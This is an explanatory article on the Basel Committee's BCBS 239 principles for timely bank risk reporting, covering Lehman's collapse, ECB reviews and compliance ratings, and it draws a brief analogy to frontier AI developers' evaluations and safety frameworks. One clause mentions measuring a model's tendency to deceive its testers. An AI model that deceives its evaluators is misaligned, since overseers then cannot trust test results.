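# BCBS 239: what banking's rules on timely risk data can teach AI developers

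## What is BCBS 239, and why might it matter to AI developers?

BCBS 239 is the usual name for *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), a standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors that writes common standards for the industry. The number 239 is the document's place in the Committee's series of publications. The standard calls on the largest banks to add up their risks across the whole firm and report the totals quickly to their leaders, both in normal times and in a crisis. The Committee gave the banks until January 2016 to comply, and most missed the deadline.

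A bank might lend to an airline from its London office, trade fuel contracts with it in New York and hold its bonds in a Singapore subsidiary. Each office records only its own part of the risk, perhaps spelling the airline's name differently. Risk data aggregation is the Committee's term for defining, gathering and processing such records so that the bank can compare its total risk with its risk appetite, the level and type of risk it has decided it is able and willing to take. If the board decides that the failure of any one airline should cost the bank no more than $500 million, the bank needs the total across its offices to check whether it is within that limit.

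### What banks could not add up in 2008

Lehman Brothers, then one of the largest American investment banks, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. All the firms that had dealt with it needed to know their exposure, meaning the amount they stood to lose, and many could not say.

Banks first had trouble identifying which companies belonged to Lehman. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), a commentary on the data problems behind the crisis, reports that Lehman had up to 8,000 subsidiaries, a figure from the lead lawyer in the bankruptcy. To calculate its total exposure, a bank had to find every contract with any of those companies, work out which names in its own files meant the same company, trace each company to the Lehman parent, value the contracts, set off what it owed against what Lehman owed, and add up the results. Many banks had grown by merger and kept the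 computer systems of the firms they bought, so one bank might hold several codes for a single Lehman company. The commentary uses Morgan Stanley as an example of the scale. If each of its roughly 3,500 subsidiaries had dealt with each Lehman company, there would have been 28 million pairs to reconcile. That is the maximum, not a count of actual dealings, but it explains why a call to the chief risk officer was not enough to get the total.

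Supervisors later collected evidence on how long firms took to add up their exposures. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of bank supervisors from seven countries, had twenty large financial firms grade their own practices in early 2009 and then interviewed fifteen of them. According to the group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), many firms could not total their exposure to other financial institutions within hours. One firm could do it within a day for a single large counterparty (the other side of a contract), but at times in the autumn of 2008 it needed the figure for a dozen or more. Working through them one at a time would have taken nearly two weeks. By comparison, Barclays announced its deal to buy Lehman's American brokerage two days after the bankruptcy.

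Two-thirds of the twenty firms graded themselves as only partly meeting the recommendation that a firm be able to estimate such exposures within hours. Actual compliance was probably worse. The supervisors found the grades too favourable overall, partly because some firms gave themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or half finished.

Other firms were slower still. *Towards a common financial language* (Haldane, 2012), a speech by the Bank of England's then executive director for financial stability, cited a 2010 finding by the same supervisors that some firms could take weeks to total exposures across their balance sheet. Even the best-run firms needed several hours or days.

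Lehman's own directors had bad figures too. Drawing on the official report into the failure, Haldane described how a $6 billion commercial property exposure was omitted by mistake, which led to serious misreporting to the board in the crucial months before the collapse. From the middle of 2007, the firm's fixed-income, real-estate and high-yield businesses each broke their own risk limits while the firm's total stayed within its limit. Haldane took this as a sign of defective aggregation, but a correct total can also stay within its limit if other businesses are well below theirs. Either way, a board that sees only the total will miss the breaches in individual businesses.

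Some banks did report their exposure to Lehman within days of the bankruptcy. Banking Day's *Lehman credit fallout contained* gave figures for four in Australia. ANZ reported US$120 million, with US$28 million owed by Lehman's holding company and US$92 million by subsidiaries. The others gave only upper limits: less than A$150 million at Commonwealth Bank, less than A$100 million at NAB and less than A$10 million at Westpac. They may have done so because they were cautious about disclosure or because they didn't know the exact amounts. These sums were small by the standards of the crisis, and a bank with a few contracts to look up had a much easier job than a Wall Street dealer.

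A bank can also build up one kind of risk in several departments without anyone seeing the total. UBS, the Swiss bank, put its losses on subprime mortgages (American home loans to borrowers with weak credit) at $18.7 billion for 2007 and reported another $19 billion of write-downs in the first quarter of 2008. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press account of the bank's report to shareholders, gives both figures. In the same report, quoted by Swissinfo, UBS admitted a "lack of comprehensive subprime risk assessment". It also blamed a bonus scheme that rewarded gross revenue regardless of its quality, an incentive that faster data would not have changed.

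People disagree about how much damage the slow figures did. Haldane went furthest, arguing that for some of the world's biggest banks the inability to aggregate risk data "proved terminal". The Senior Supervisors Group mainly blamed banks' practice of financing long-term assets with short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped providing. That account fits Lehman better. A prompt risk report would not have brought its lenders back in September 2008, though one a year earlier might have led the firm to reduce some of the positions that frightened them. The supervisors did observe that firms with well-developed systems for tracking counterparties could hedge early and react quickly when exposures jumped. They based this on interviews and did not compare the losses of firms with good and bad systems.

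### From the crisis to a standard

In March 2008, before Lehman failed, the Senior Supervisors Group named responsive risk reporting as one of four practices that separated the firms that had coped from those that had not. By October 2009, many firms had still not fixed the weaknesses it had identified, partly because the people who brought in revenue outranked the people who measured risk, and partly because underinvestment had delayed earlier computer projects. Money and Banking adds that managers whose pay came out of current profits had an incentive to postpone an expensive merger of systems.

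The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 group of large economies, turned the complaint into a demand. In November 2011 it published a progress report on the supervision of systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs. *Intensity and Effectiveness of SIFI Supervision* (2011) recommended that the Board and the standard-setters write down what supervisors expect of a firm's data aggregation, so that firms, supervisors and the officials who wind up failing banks could be confident that internal reports captured the risks accurately. It set a deadline of the beginning of 2016 for the most important banks, to coincide with the first phase of the extra capital they would have to hold.

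In that report, the Board observed that firms had growing trouble keeping their data accurate and complete as they moved from quarterly to monthly to weekly reporting. It attributed this to computer systems that did not work together. Where staff assemble a report by hand, a shorter interval also leaves them less time to check it, so a supervisor who simply demands more frequent reports may get worse ones.

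The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision took up the recommendation, consulted on a draft in June 2012 and issued the final text on 9 January 2013. It acted partly because it feared that banks would slow their work on data systems as memories of the crisis faded. Better systems require money and staff immediately but may bring benefits only in the long term.

The deadline applied to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. The Financial Stability Board names these banks and updates the list each November. The first list had 29 banks, according to an announcement that the financial news site Mondo Visione republished. Banks added after 2012 had three years from their designation to meet the standard.

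The Committee cannot compel any bank to do anything. Its members are national authorities, its standards have no force of law, and a standard binds a bank only once the bank's supervisor applies it. In practice, that supervisor is the Federal Reserve for a large American bank and the European Central Bank for a large bank in the euro area. So BCBS 239 "strongly suggested" that national supervisors extend the standard to banks that matter mainly within one country, and let them decide whether to apply it more widely. Two banks under the same international standard can therefore face quite different pressure to meet it.

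The standard also could not solve all of the Lehman problem, because a bank can tidy its own records and still not know which companies belong to a counterparty. A parallel project addressed this with the Legal Entity Identifier, a unique 20-character code for every company that trades in financial markets, linked to data on who owns whom. The code becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others. Money and Banking reported 683,040 codes in October 2017 and still called for governments to make them compulsory.

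### The same question for AI

AI companies have a related problem. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It produces a model through a training run, a computation that can last weeks or months and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its performance. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same run can have different abilities, and the developer may not know how they differ until it tests them. Later rounds of training, or access to new tools, can change a model's abilities again after the main run has ended.

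The usual test is a capability evaluation, in which testers set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how often it succeeds. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that ties measured capabilities or risks to the safeguards the company must have in place. A threshold in such a framework works roughly like a limit in a bank's risk appetite. A key risk indicator is a quantity that risk managers watch because its movement signals rising risk. In 2011, the Financial Stability Board counted the use of these indicators among the marks of a strong risk department. A bank might watch how much of its borrowing it has to renew each day, and an AI developer might watch how the success rate on hacking tasks changes from one checkpoint to the next.

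In both banking and AI development, it matters how old the figures are when somebody acts on them. The latest figures are oldest just before a new report arrives, when their age equals the reporting interval (the time between the dates that successive reports describe) plus the production time (how long a report takes to reach the people who decide). If a monthly report takes ten days to reach the directors, they are working from figures about forty days old just before the next one arrives.

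A risk report that takes forty days may be adequate for a bank's home loans. In that time, a model in training can pass through many checkpoints, and developers now release models within weeks of each other, so a report on one model may reach decision-makers after the company has started using its successor. Banks have had more than a decade to make their risk reporting timely, with a written standard, a deadline and supervisors who could penalise them. Their task was easier in one respect, because most of a bank's exposures are sums of money, which a competent system can add, whereas nobody has a common unit for a model's skill at hacking and its tendency to deceive its testers. Even so, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision did not insist on a single measure for every kind of risk. It asked banks to make clear how each system arrived at its totals, so that a board could judge how far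 to rely on them.

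## What does BCBS 239 require, and how fast must a bank report?

In BCBS 239, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told each bank to work out how quickly each of its risks can change, to report at a speed that fits, and to show that it can report faster in a crisis. It set no general deadline in hours or days. It also limited how far a bank may lower the quality of its figures to report sooner, so the rules on speed have to be read with the rules on accuracy and completeness.

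The 14 Principles fall into four groups. Principles 1 and 2 cover governance and computer systems, 3 to 6 cover gathering and adding up data, 7 to 11 cover reports to a bank's leaders, and 12 to 14 cover the work of supervisors. They apply to the data and the main models that a bank uses to manage risk, even when it pays another company to process them.

### Governance and systems

Under Principle 1, a bank's board and senior managers approve the arrangements for risk data and see that they have enough money and staff. They should also know what the totals leave out and why. A subsidiary may be missing, staff may be copying figures by hand, or a country's law may forbid the bank from sending customer data abroad. People who do not run the process should check that it works.

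Mergers left many banks with duplicate systems before 2008, and BCBS 239 includes a rule on acquisitions. Before a large acquisition, a bank should examine the other firm's risk data, and its board should consider how the deal would affect the bank's own risk totals when deciding whether to go ahead. The bank should then set a timetable for combining the two firms' systems.

Under Principle 2, a bank's systems should support risk reporting in a crisis as well as in normal times. A bank with poor systems can get by in normal times if enough people work on spreadsheets. In a crisis, directors and supervisors ask for more figures more often, the same people cannot keep up, and it is too late to build better systems.

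The Committee therefore told banks to cover risk reporting in their continuity plans, which set out how a bank keeps working when a building, a supplier or a computer system fails. Each bank should also use single identifiers or a common naming rule for customers, counterparties, accounts and legal entities across the group. A bank may organise its data under several models, but it should then have automatic procedures to reconcile them. The department that enters a record is responsible for keeping it correct and current, and shares responsibility for the controls with the IT department.

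The European Central Bank (ECB) checked 25 large euro-area banks against the Principles. According to the ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018), where banks used separate systems for different kinds of report, staff had to do slow, expensive work to reconcile the figures. Some banks' risk systems could not handle an individual customer's transactions.

### Adding up the data

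Under Principle 3, on accuracy, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted banks to automate most of their data aggregation, because manual work makes mistakes more likely, and to control risk data as strictly as accounting data. Where staff still work by hand, the bank should document what they do, explain why it is appropriate and propose ways to reduce its effect on accuracy.

The Committee also made a data dictionary a precondition. The dictionary lists the terms a bank uses, with one definition for each. Without it, one office might count a loan as in default after three missed payments, and another only when the borrower files for bankruptcy. The sum of their figures would have no clear meaning, even if both offices counted correctly.

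Under Principle 4, on completeness, the totals should cover every material exposure across the group, including guarantees and other promises that do not appear as assets in the accounts. Staff should be able to break the totals down by business line, legal entity, industry, region and other groupings, because a dangerous concentration may show up in only one of these breakdowns.

Principle 5 requires data to be timely, which the Committee defines narrowly as available soon enough for the bank to produce its reports at the frequency it has set. By that definition alone, a bank that reported once a year could count very old figures as timely. To prevent this, Principle 10 ties reporting frequency to how fast a risk can change, and supervisors must review whether the bank's chosen frequencies give it up-to-date data.

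For some risks, a bank should be able to produce totals rapidly in a crisis. The Committee gave five examples of such critical risks in paragraph 46, without claiming that the list was complete:

- The total credit exposure to a large corporate borrower. Loans to households usually change less over a short period, although they may also contain large concentrations.
- The exposure to counterparties, for example through derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The amount a counterparty owes can change with every market move.
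- Trading positions, the limits on them, and concentrations by sector and region.
- Signs of trouble with liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time), such as cash flows, settlements and funding.
- Operational indicators that cannot wait, such as whether systems are running and whether anyone has gained unauthorised access.

Most of these are sums of money that change with markets. The last is different, because a bank must report a break-in to a computer system quickly, even though it may not be able to put a monetary figure on the break-in when it discovers it.

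Principle 6 covers ad hoc requests for risk data. A bank can decide in advance which figures go into a regular report, but to answer an unexpected question it needs the underlying records, labelled so that staff can sort them in new ways. The Committee gives the example of a request for credit exposures to a list of countries on a given date, across all business lines and regions. Banks should also be able to adjust their totals when they reorganise or when regulations change.

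### One request, step by step

This example and its numbers are invented. A bank has its head office in Madrid and subsidiaries in London, New York and Singapore. One evening a foreign government announces that it may stop paying its debts, and the chief risk officer asks for the bank's total exposure to that country as of the close of business. The bank's limit for the country is $5 billion. The table compares two versions of the bank, one with common identifiers and automatic data feeds, and the other with separate systems and manual work.

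| Step | Common identifiers, automatic feeds | Separate systems, manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Settle what counts as exposure to the country | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Extract the four companies' records for the same date | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Match borrowers to their parent companies and countries | 1 hour | 4 days |
| Convert currencies and remove double counting | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Reconcile the result with the accounts | 2 hours | 3 days |
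| Check the figure and write it up | 3 hours | 1 day |
| Total | 10 hours | 12 working days |

At the slow bank, London classifies borrowers by where they are registered, while Madrid uses where their parent company is based. The two offices need a day to notice the difference and agree on a rule, which a data dictionary would have settled beforehand. Singapore's records arrive in a spreadsheet. After three days the chief risk officer can add up the raw figures from Madrid ($2.0 billion), London ($1.4 billion), New York ($0.9 billion) and Singapore ($0.6 billion). The total is $4.9 billion, which appears to be within the bank's limit.

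Staff then match borrowers by comparing names and addresses one by one, because each office uses a different code for the same company. They find that London left out $0.4 billion of loans to Dutch companies whose parent is in the troubled country, and that a $0.2 billion loan was counted twice, once in Singapore, which made it, and once in New York, which guaranteed it. The corrected total is $5.1 billion, so the bank was over its limit on the evening of the request but only learns this twelve working days later. Staff spend seven of those days matching borrowers and reconciling the result with the accounts.

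Real banks have run into similar obstacles. In its 2018 review, the ECB found that subsidiaries' records were not accurate or complete enough for flexible reporting in the time available, and that banks relied too heavily on printed sheets, scanned documents and similar files. It also held a fire drill to test whether banks could answer a sudden request for risk data by a short deadline. Some banks could not deliver group-wide figures in time, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline for liquidity figures. The ECB listed introducing one customer key for the whole group as a good practice. In the example, such a key would remove most of the four days of matching.

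More recently, when supervisors asked for detailed figures at short notice and more often, some banks went back to compiling reports by hand, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Committee doubted that these banks could keep this up through a long crisis.

### What a bank may leave out

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects banks to meet all the Principles on aggregation and reporting at once, so a bank should not normally sacrifice accuracy for speed. Paragraph 22 allows trade-offs in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about a new or unknown kind of risk. The bank needs a policy for such trade-offs, its leaders should know the figures' shortcomings, and no trade-off may materially affect a decision about risk.

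In the invented example, reporting $4.9 billion on the third day without any caveat would fail that last condition, because the chief risk officer would see no breach and might allow more lending. The bank could still send the figure early with a warning that it was too close to the limit to rely on and didn't yet include London's foreign-registered borrowers. That warning would be enough reason to stop new loans while the matching went on.

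The materiality rule in paragraph 23 works in a similar way. In exceptional cases, a bank may leave out information that would not have changed decision-makers' judgement. The missing Dutch loans were about 8% of the corrected total, but they put the bank over its limit, so they were material. The Committee told banks to consider the type of risk and its possible future effect as well as the size of what they omit.

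Paragraph 25 lets a bank use expert judgement only as an exception. For example, if Singapore's records did not show which country a few borrowers belonged to, an experienced credit officer might estimate their share. The bank should record the method and criteria so that an independent reviewer can follow them.

These exceptions are harder to use than they look, because a bank can't judge whether a rough figure is good enough without knowing roughly how wrong it could be. Banks with the worst records are the least able to estimate that.

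### Reports and how often they appear

Principles 7 to 11 cover the reports that directors and managers read. Under Principle 7, staff reconcile each report with the underlying data and keep a list of the automatic and manual checks they apply. Reports may use estimates from models and stress tests, which calculate what a bank would lose in a bad scenario, but the bank should set expectations for their reliability. Under Principle 8, reports should cover all material risks, compare them with the bank's limits and look ahead as well as back. Under Principle 9, reports should be clear. Directors need more interpretation than the specialists below them, and they should complain if they don't get it. Principle 11 requires the bank to send reports quickly to the right people and keep them confidential.

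Under Principle 10, the board and senior managers decide how often they need each report, taking into account how fast the risk can change and how much the report matters to their decisions. They should raise the frequency in a crisis. The bank should also set deadlines for producing each report, in normal times and in a crisis, and routinely test whether staff can produce accurate reports on time.

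In a crisis, supervisors expect all relevant and critical reports on credit, market and liquidity positions to be available "within a very short period of time". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision never gave a specific time limit, though it added that a bank may need some positions immediately, within the same day.

There is a good case for leaving the reporting frequency open. An hourly report on home loans would cost a great deal and give the board almost no new information, while a daily report on trading positions could be too slow when markets are under stress. But the people who set the frequency also run the bank that pays for the reports, so a supervisor who finds a report too slow has to argue for a faster one risk by risk.

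The ECB found that some banks used this freedom poorly. Many had no policy on how often to report all their material risks under stress. In a few cases, banks reported on credit risk or on interest-rate risk outside the trading business only about every 90 days, even during stress tests. Some more advanced banks had chosen in advance a set of figures that they normally produced monthly and would produce weekly or daily in a crisis. Their internal auditors had reviewed the set. Some aimed to make most decisions within 24 hours under stress.

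### What supervisors may do

Under Principle 12, supervisors periodically review each bank's compliance. They may ask for figures on a chosen risk at short notice, as in the ECB's fire drill, and use the work of the bank's auditors. They should test the bank in normal and crisis conditions, including a sudden jump in business volume.

If supervisors find weaknesses, Principle 13 calls for them to set the bank a deadline for fixing the problems and to take stronger action if it misses the deadline. They can supervise the bank more closely, order an independent review, or impose a capital add-on, which is extra capital the bank must hold because of its weaknesses. If bad data seriously weaken a bank's control of its risks, supervisors should be able to cap those risks or the growth of the business. They may also delay a new venture or an acquisition until the bank shows that it can aggregate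 the new risks. The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that supervisors had rarely used the harsher measures.

Principle 14 asks the supervisor in a bank's home country to work with supervisors in the other countries where the bank operates. In the invented example, the authorities in Britain, the United States and Singapore would share what they knew about the local subsidiaries with the home supervisor and try not to examine the same systems twice.

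### How old the figures get

Call the reporting interval T and the production time L. If one report describes the bank on day 0, the next describes it on day T and arrives on day T + L. Just before it arrives, the directors' newest figures are still those for day 0:

information age = T + L

A report's figures are already L days old when it arrives. They keep ageing until the next report arrives T days later, so their average age over time is L + T/2 days.

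The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) states that in many cases banks had taken 40 or more working days to produce monthly risk reports. A month has about 21 working days, so by the time the next report arrives, the figures in the last one could be 21 + 40 = 61 working days old, or nearly three months. For example, leaving public holidays aside, a bank that needed 40 working days would deliver its January 2024 report on 27 March and its February report on 25 April. Until then, the directors would still be working from the position on 31 January.

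The next table applies the formula to several combinations, in working days. The 40-day production time is the ECB's finding, the 20-day time is the limit it now expects, and the rest are illustrations.

| Report | Interval (T) | Production time (L) | Age on arrival | Age just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, slow | 21 | 40 | 40 | 61 |
| Weekly, slow | 5 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Monthly, at the ECB's limit | 21 | 20 | 20 | 41 |
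| Quarterly, at the ECB's limit | 63 | 20 | 20 | 83 |
| Daily, ready the next day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A slow bank that switched from monthly to weekly reports would still have figures up to nine weeks old, and its staff would always be working on eight reports at once. It would do better to halve the production time and keep reporting monthly. A one-off request, such as the one about country exposure, has no reporting interval, so the age of the answer on arrival is just the production time.

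It is unclear how common the 40-day reports were. In 2018 the ECB found "a few cases", in credit risk and interest-rate risk, of reports arriving about 60 days (roughly 40 working days) after their reference date. By 2024 it wrote of many cases. The later wording may reflect what inspectors found in between, but neither document gives a count. The 2018 review also put the figure at around 30 days under stress, which is still slow for a crisis that unfolds over a weekend. If a bank combined the 60-day production time with the 90-day interval, its figures could have been 150 days old, though the ECB did not report that the two occurred together.

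### The ECB's limit of 20 working days

The Guide comes closer to giving euro-area banks a number for how quickly to report. The ECB said that the Guide explains how it applies existing law and sets out "minimum supervisory expectations", but adds no new requirements. The Guide asks banks to set the reporting interval and the production time together, so that managers can react to a change in time to keep the bank within its limits.

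A bank should report volatile risks more often than stable ones. It should give its leaders the results of its own capital adequacy assessment at least quarterly, and more often if its size or business requires it. The ECB wrote that a bank will generally be unable to react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days to produce. As the table shows, a quarterly report that just meets this limit can still leave directors with figures about four months old, so producing reports quickly is not enough if the bank reports too seldom.

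The ECB set no figure for how quickly banks must report in a crisis. It expects them to answer ad hoc requests in enough detail, down to the individual customer where necessary, for single companies and for the whole group. Scattered systems and manual work should not slow them down. When the European Banking Federation, an industry lobby group, asked which figures banks would need faster under stress, the ECB replied that this depended on the crisis and that banks had to define the situations relevant to them. The exchange appears in the ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation*, which answers the 308 comments it received on a draft in 2023.

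Several banking associations called the 20-day limit unsuitable and unachievable. They argued that a longer production time allows a more complete report, and that managers can meanwhile rely on flash reports, which give quick preliminary figures. The ECB answered that some risk reports arrived too late to be useful, so managers based their decisions on other sources. The 61 days therefore measure only the age of the official figures. Managers at a slow bank may have learned a good deal from other sources, though without the checks that a risk report goes through.

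The banks have a fair point about flash reports. A weekly flash report that takes two days would never be more than seven working days old, while a monthly report at the ECB's limit could be as much as 41 working days old. The flash report's usefulness depends on how close its figures come to the final ones. The ECB asked banks to compare flash and final figures regularly and act when they differ materially.

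Banks also disputed how much preparation they had to do in advance. They asked to document data lineage (the path of a figure from its source to the report) only at the level of computer systems, or to work out the details on request. The ECB insisted on tracing individual data fields for the most important risk indicators. It argued that when staff reconstruct lineage on request, figures are harder to produce quickly in a crisis, and errors take longer to find and correct at their source.

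UniCredit, an Italian bank, wanted the 20 days to end when its data were available, because the committee due to discuss them might not meet until several days later. The ECB refused, saying that banks should send out risk reports regardless of when committees meet, and should report a breach of a risk limit immediately.

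## How far have banks complied, and why has it taken so long?

The main public record of compliance with BCBS 239 comes from national supervisors, who rate each bank against the Principles. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes the totals every few years, but not individual banks' ratings. In the newest ratings, only two of 31 banks fully complied as of June 2022, six and a half years after the deadline.

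### How supervisors rate a bank

Supervisors rate banks from 1 to 4 on each of the eleven Principles for banks, using a scale the Basel Committee set out in its 2023 report. A 4 means the bank's existing systems and procedures fully achieve the Principle's objective. A 3 means the bank largely complies and needs only minor changes. A 2 means it is "materially non-compliant" and needs significant changes, and a 1 means it has not adopted the Principle.

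A bank counts as fully compliant only if it gets a 4 on every Principle. If 78% of banks got a 4 on each of the eleven Principles, and a bank's rating on one had no connection with its rating on another, about 6.5% of banks (0.78¹¹), or two in 31, would get a 4 on all eleven. Real ratings are connected, because a bank with poor systems tends to do badly on several Principles at once, so the actual share of 4s was probably below 78%. Still, a bank can fall short of full compliance because it has a little work left on one Principle.

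Most banks were rated 3 or 4 across the Principles in 2022, so the count of two in 31 makes them look further behind than they were. It is more worrying that the share rated 2, which means a bank still has a lot to do, had grown since 2019 on about half of the Principles.

The Committee uses "compliance" loosely. Some countries never wrote the Principles into their own rules, so a bank there may receive a rating of 2 without breaking any law.

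### From the deadline to the latest ratings

In a survey that the Basel Committee published in January 2015, 14 of the 31 participating banks said they would not fully comply by the January 2016 deadline, according to a post on the Open Legal Blog Archive.

The Basel Committee's early reports relied on banks' self-assessments. For its March 2017 report, the Committee asked supervisors instead. They found that only one bank had fully complied by the deadline, and the Committee called overall compliance unsatisfactory. A year later, the Basel Committee (2018) wrote that most banks had made "at best, marginal progress" during 2017 and that many had pushed back the date by which they expected to comply.

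Three banks were rated 4 on every Principle in the 2017 assessment. The Basel Committee reported in April 2020 that no bank had that result at the end of 2018, even though the average rating had risen for every Principle and no bank was rated 1 on any of them.

| Report published | Position described | Banks assessed | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 2016 | 30 | 1 |
| June 2018 | 2017 | 30 | 3 |
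| April 2020 | End of 2018 | 34 | 0 |
| November 2023 | June 2022 | 31 | 2 |

The Committee partly attributed the fall from three to none to banks analysing their own data more thoroughly and widening their projects to apply the standard. A bank can therefore lose a top rating because it has found faults that were already there.

The sample also changed, because the Financial Stability Board kept adding banks to its list. In its 2023 report, the Committee compared results over time for 29 banks in 2017, 30 in 2019 (assessed as of the end of 2018) and 31 in 2022. The first two numbers are lower than those it gave when it first published the results, possibly because it dropped some banks to keep the group comparable. The 31 banks in 2022 come from eleven countries and include none from China, although several Chinese banks are on the Board's list.

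By the Committee's count, the sample grew by only one bank between 2019 and 2022. If that bank scored 2 and joined 30 banks with an average of 3, the average would drop by about 0.03. New banks alone therefore probably don't explain much of what happened next to the average.

The average ratings for timeliness (Principle 5) and the accuracy of risk reports (Principle 7) fell between 2019 and 2022, as fewer banks got a 4 and more got a 2. The average for governance (Principle 1) slipped slightly even though more banks got a 4, because more also got a 2 and one dropped to a 1. The averages for completeness, adaptability and clarity hardly moved.

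Banks may not have become slower in those years. The Committee cautioned that some supervisors had begun examining banks more intrusively, and that the Covid-19 pandemic and other shocks had exposed weaknesses. During the pandemic, supervisors asked for data so often that they could watch banks' reporting in near real time. A bank that struggled in 2020 might have struggled just as much in 2019 if anyone had asked it for the same figures. If so, the later ratings are more reliable, because they reflect how banks performed when someone urgently needed the data.

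One bank in the 2023 report used to collect most of its risk data as group totals. It realised only when markets came under stress that it also needed ready access to data on its exposure to individual counterparties.

The Basel Committee's next text on the subject, a January 2026 newsletter titled *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, included no ratings. It draws on meetings with supervisors and the industry, and describes familiar problems. Banks had trouble tracing data from source to report, some could not produce timely, accurate and complete reports at short notice, and international banks struggled to align their subsidiaries' practices.

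### The euro area up to November 2026

The ECB publishes supervisory results every year, so its findings extend more than four years beyond the Basel ratings. It reviewed 25 large banks between 2016 and 2018 and found that none had fully followed the Principles. It inspected banks' risk data again between 2022 and 2024, and its 2024 guide still described monthly reports that took 40 working days or more.

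Every year, the ECB scores each bank in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) and decides how much capital the bank must hold. In 2024, 11% of banks got a worse score than the year before, often because of weaknesses in risk data and reporting, according to *ECB 2024 aggregated SREP results report*, a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. A year later, the ECB wrote in *Risultati aggregati SREP 2025* (2025) of "long-standing deficiencies" in banks' ability to report risks and in the computer systems behind the reports.

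The ECB published its next results, covering 108 banks, on 19 November 2026. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reported for Dow Jones that the ECB had found that poor data quality, weak IT architecture and too much manual work still hampered risk management. The Basel Committee gave a similar diagnosis in 2020.

The ECB imposed new measures on 78 banks in 2026 to correct weaknesses of all kinds. Risk data and risk reporting were among the main subjects, along with bad loans and the effectiveness of boards (Becker 2026, *EZB*, Reuters). The number of new measures fell by about half from the previous year. Banks may have improved, but the ECB may also have issued fewer measures because it had decided to give priority to the most serious weaknesses.

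In the same results, 92% of banks had deficiencies in cyber security, the management of outside suppliers or IT controls. That figure doesn't cover risk data, and the news reports gave no number for banks with weak risk reporting. The ECB did not regard the work as finished, and its priorities for 2027 to 2029 include getting banks to fix their risk data by agreed deadlines, according to *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026), a news agency story in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

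### Old systems and manual work

Most of what outsiders know about the causes of the delay comes from supervisors, who can inspect a bank's systems and question its staff but also have an interest in blaming the bank. Consultants have an interest too, because they sell help with the repairs, and banks have an interest in describing the delay as unavoidable. A cause that all three groups agree on is probably real.

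The Basel Committee and banks' representatives agree that separate old systems, and the manual work needed to connect them, slowed banks down. The Committee has described some version of this problem in its assessments since 2018, and the representatives raised it in the meetings that informed the 2026 newsletter.

The ratings also support this explanation. In supervisors' first assessment, more than half of the banks largely or fully complied with each Principle except the one on data architecture and IT (Principle 2), according to Digital Finance Analytics' *Basel Committee’s Adverse Assessment of G-SIBs Risk-Reporting Practices Is Credit Negative*, a republished credit comment. At the end of 2018, nine banks were still materially non-compliant with Principle 2. The Basel Committee observed in 2020 that banks with more automated reporting were better able to apply the standard. It accepted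 some manual work for stable risks, but noted that manual work is generally less effective for more complex or volatile risks.

Banks often can't replace one system until they have changed another. Suppose a bank wants to give each customer a single code across the whole group. The loan system at one subsidiary has no room for the code, so the bank must replace that system first. The new system needs a common format for loan records, and the finance department can't agree to a format until it has finished changing its own software. A delay in one project holds up those that depend on it, and a merger adds another set of systems. In 2018 the Committee named the complexity and interdependence of IT projects as the main reason for banks' delay in complying.

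New systems can create the same mess as old ones. At one bank in the 2023 report, different parts of the group had built their own data lakes and managed them in different ways. Data lakes are central stores that hold large amounts of data in their original form. Some of the data was unused and some was duplicated. The bank had to list all the lakes, work out which ones served a business need and plan how to cut the number. Local laws, tight budgets and a lack of experts slowed the work in some countries. Buying modern technology would not have been enough to solve the problem, because it came from departments spending money without coordination.

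Some banks hope that artificial intelligence will automate documenting and tracing data. The Basel Committee found in 2023 that such technology had not yet made a material difference, and in 2026 it described adoption as still at an early stage. Part of the difficulty is that these tools need good data to produce good results, and many banks hoped to use them because their data were poor.

### Money and attention from the top

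According to the Basel Committee in 2023, many banks had drawn up plans to comply, but the programmes were often underfunded and too narrow, and boards and senior managers paid them too little attention. Several banks had also failed to assess how much their projects depended on one another. At some banks, directors were not aware of the data problems, so they did not provide enough money or staff, or hold anyone responsible for solving them.

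The Committee's case studies give this explanation some support. In three of the projects that went well, the chief executive chaired the committee that monitored the work. One was at the bank that cut down its data lakes. Another was at a bank that needed individual transactions from its subsidiaries, which its head office could not previously combine at group level. The chief executive's committee met monthly, the board and the supervisors checked progress every six months, and the bank can now add up transactions across the group.

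The third bank assigned each set of data to named owners, who are responsible for it from its source to the final report. Anyone unsure what a figure means can ask its owners, who must also fix any errors. The bank started with its main business areas around the world and left the smaller subsidiaries for later.

Supervisors chose these cases because the projects offered useful lessons, and the Committee did not compare them with failed projects, some of which may also have been chaired by a chief executive. Chief executives may also be more willing to lead projects that already look likely to succeed. The Committee acknowledged that good governance alone can't overcome old systems and fragmented data.

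The finding about money is harder to check. The Committee published no amounts, so outsiders can't compare spending at the compliant banks with spending at the others. A programme that runs late will also tend to look underfunded, whatever its budget was. But supervisors had seen the plans and budgets, and in the meetings behind the 2026 newsletter, some of the banks' own representatives also stressed the importance of lasting board support and of investment in teaching staff to use data.

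### Costs now, benefits later

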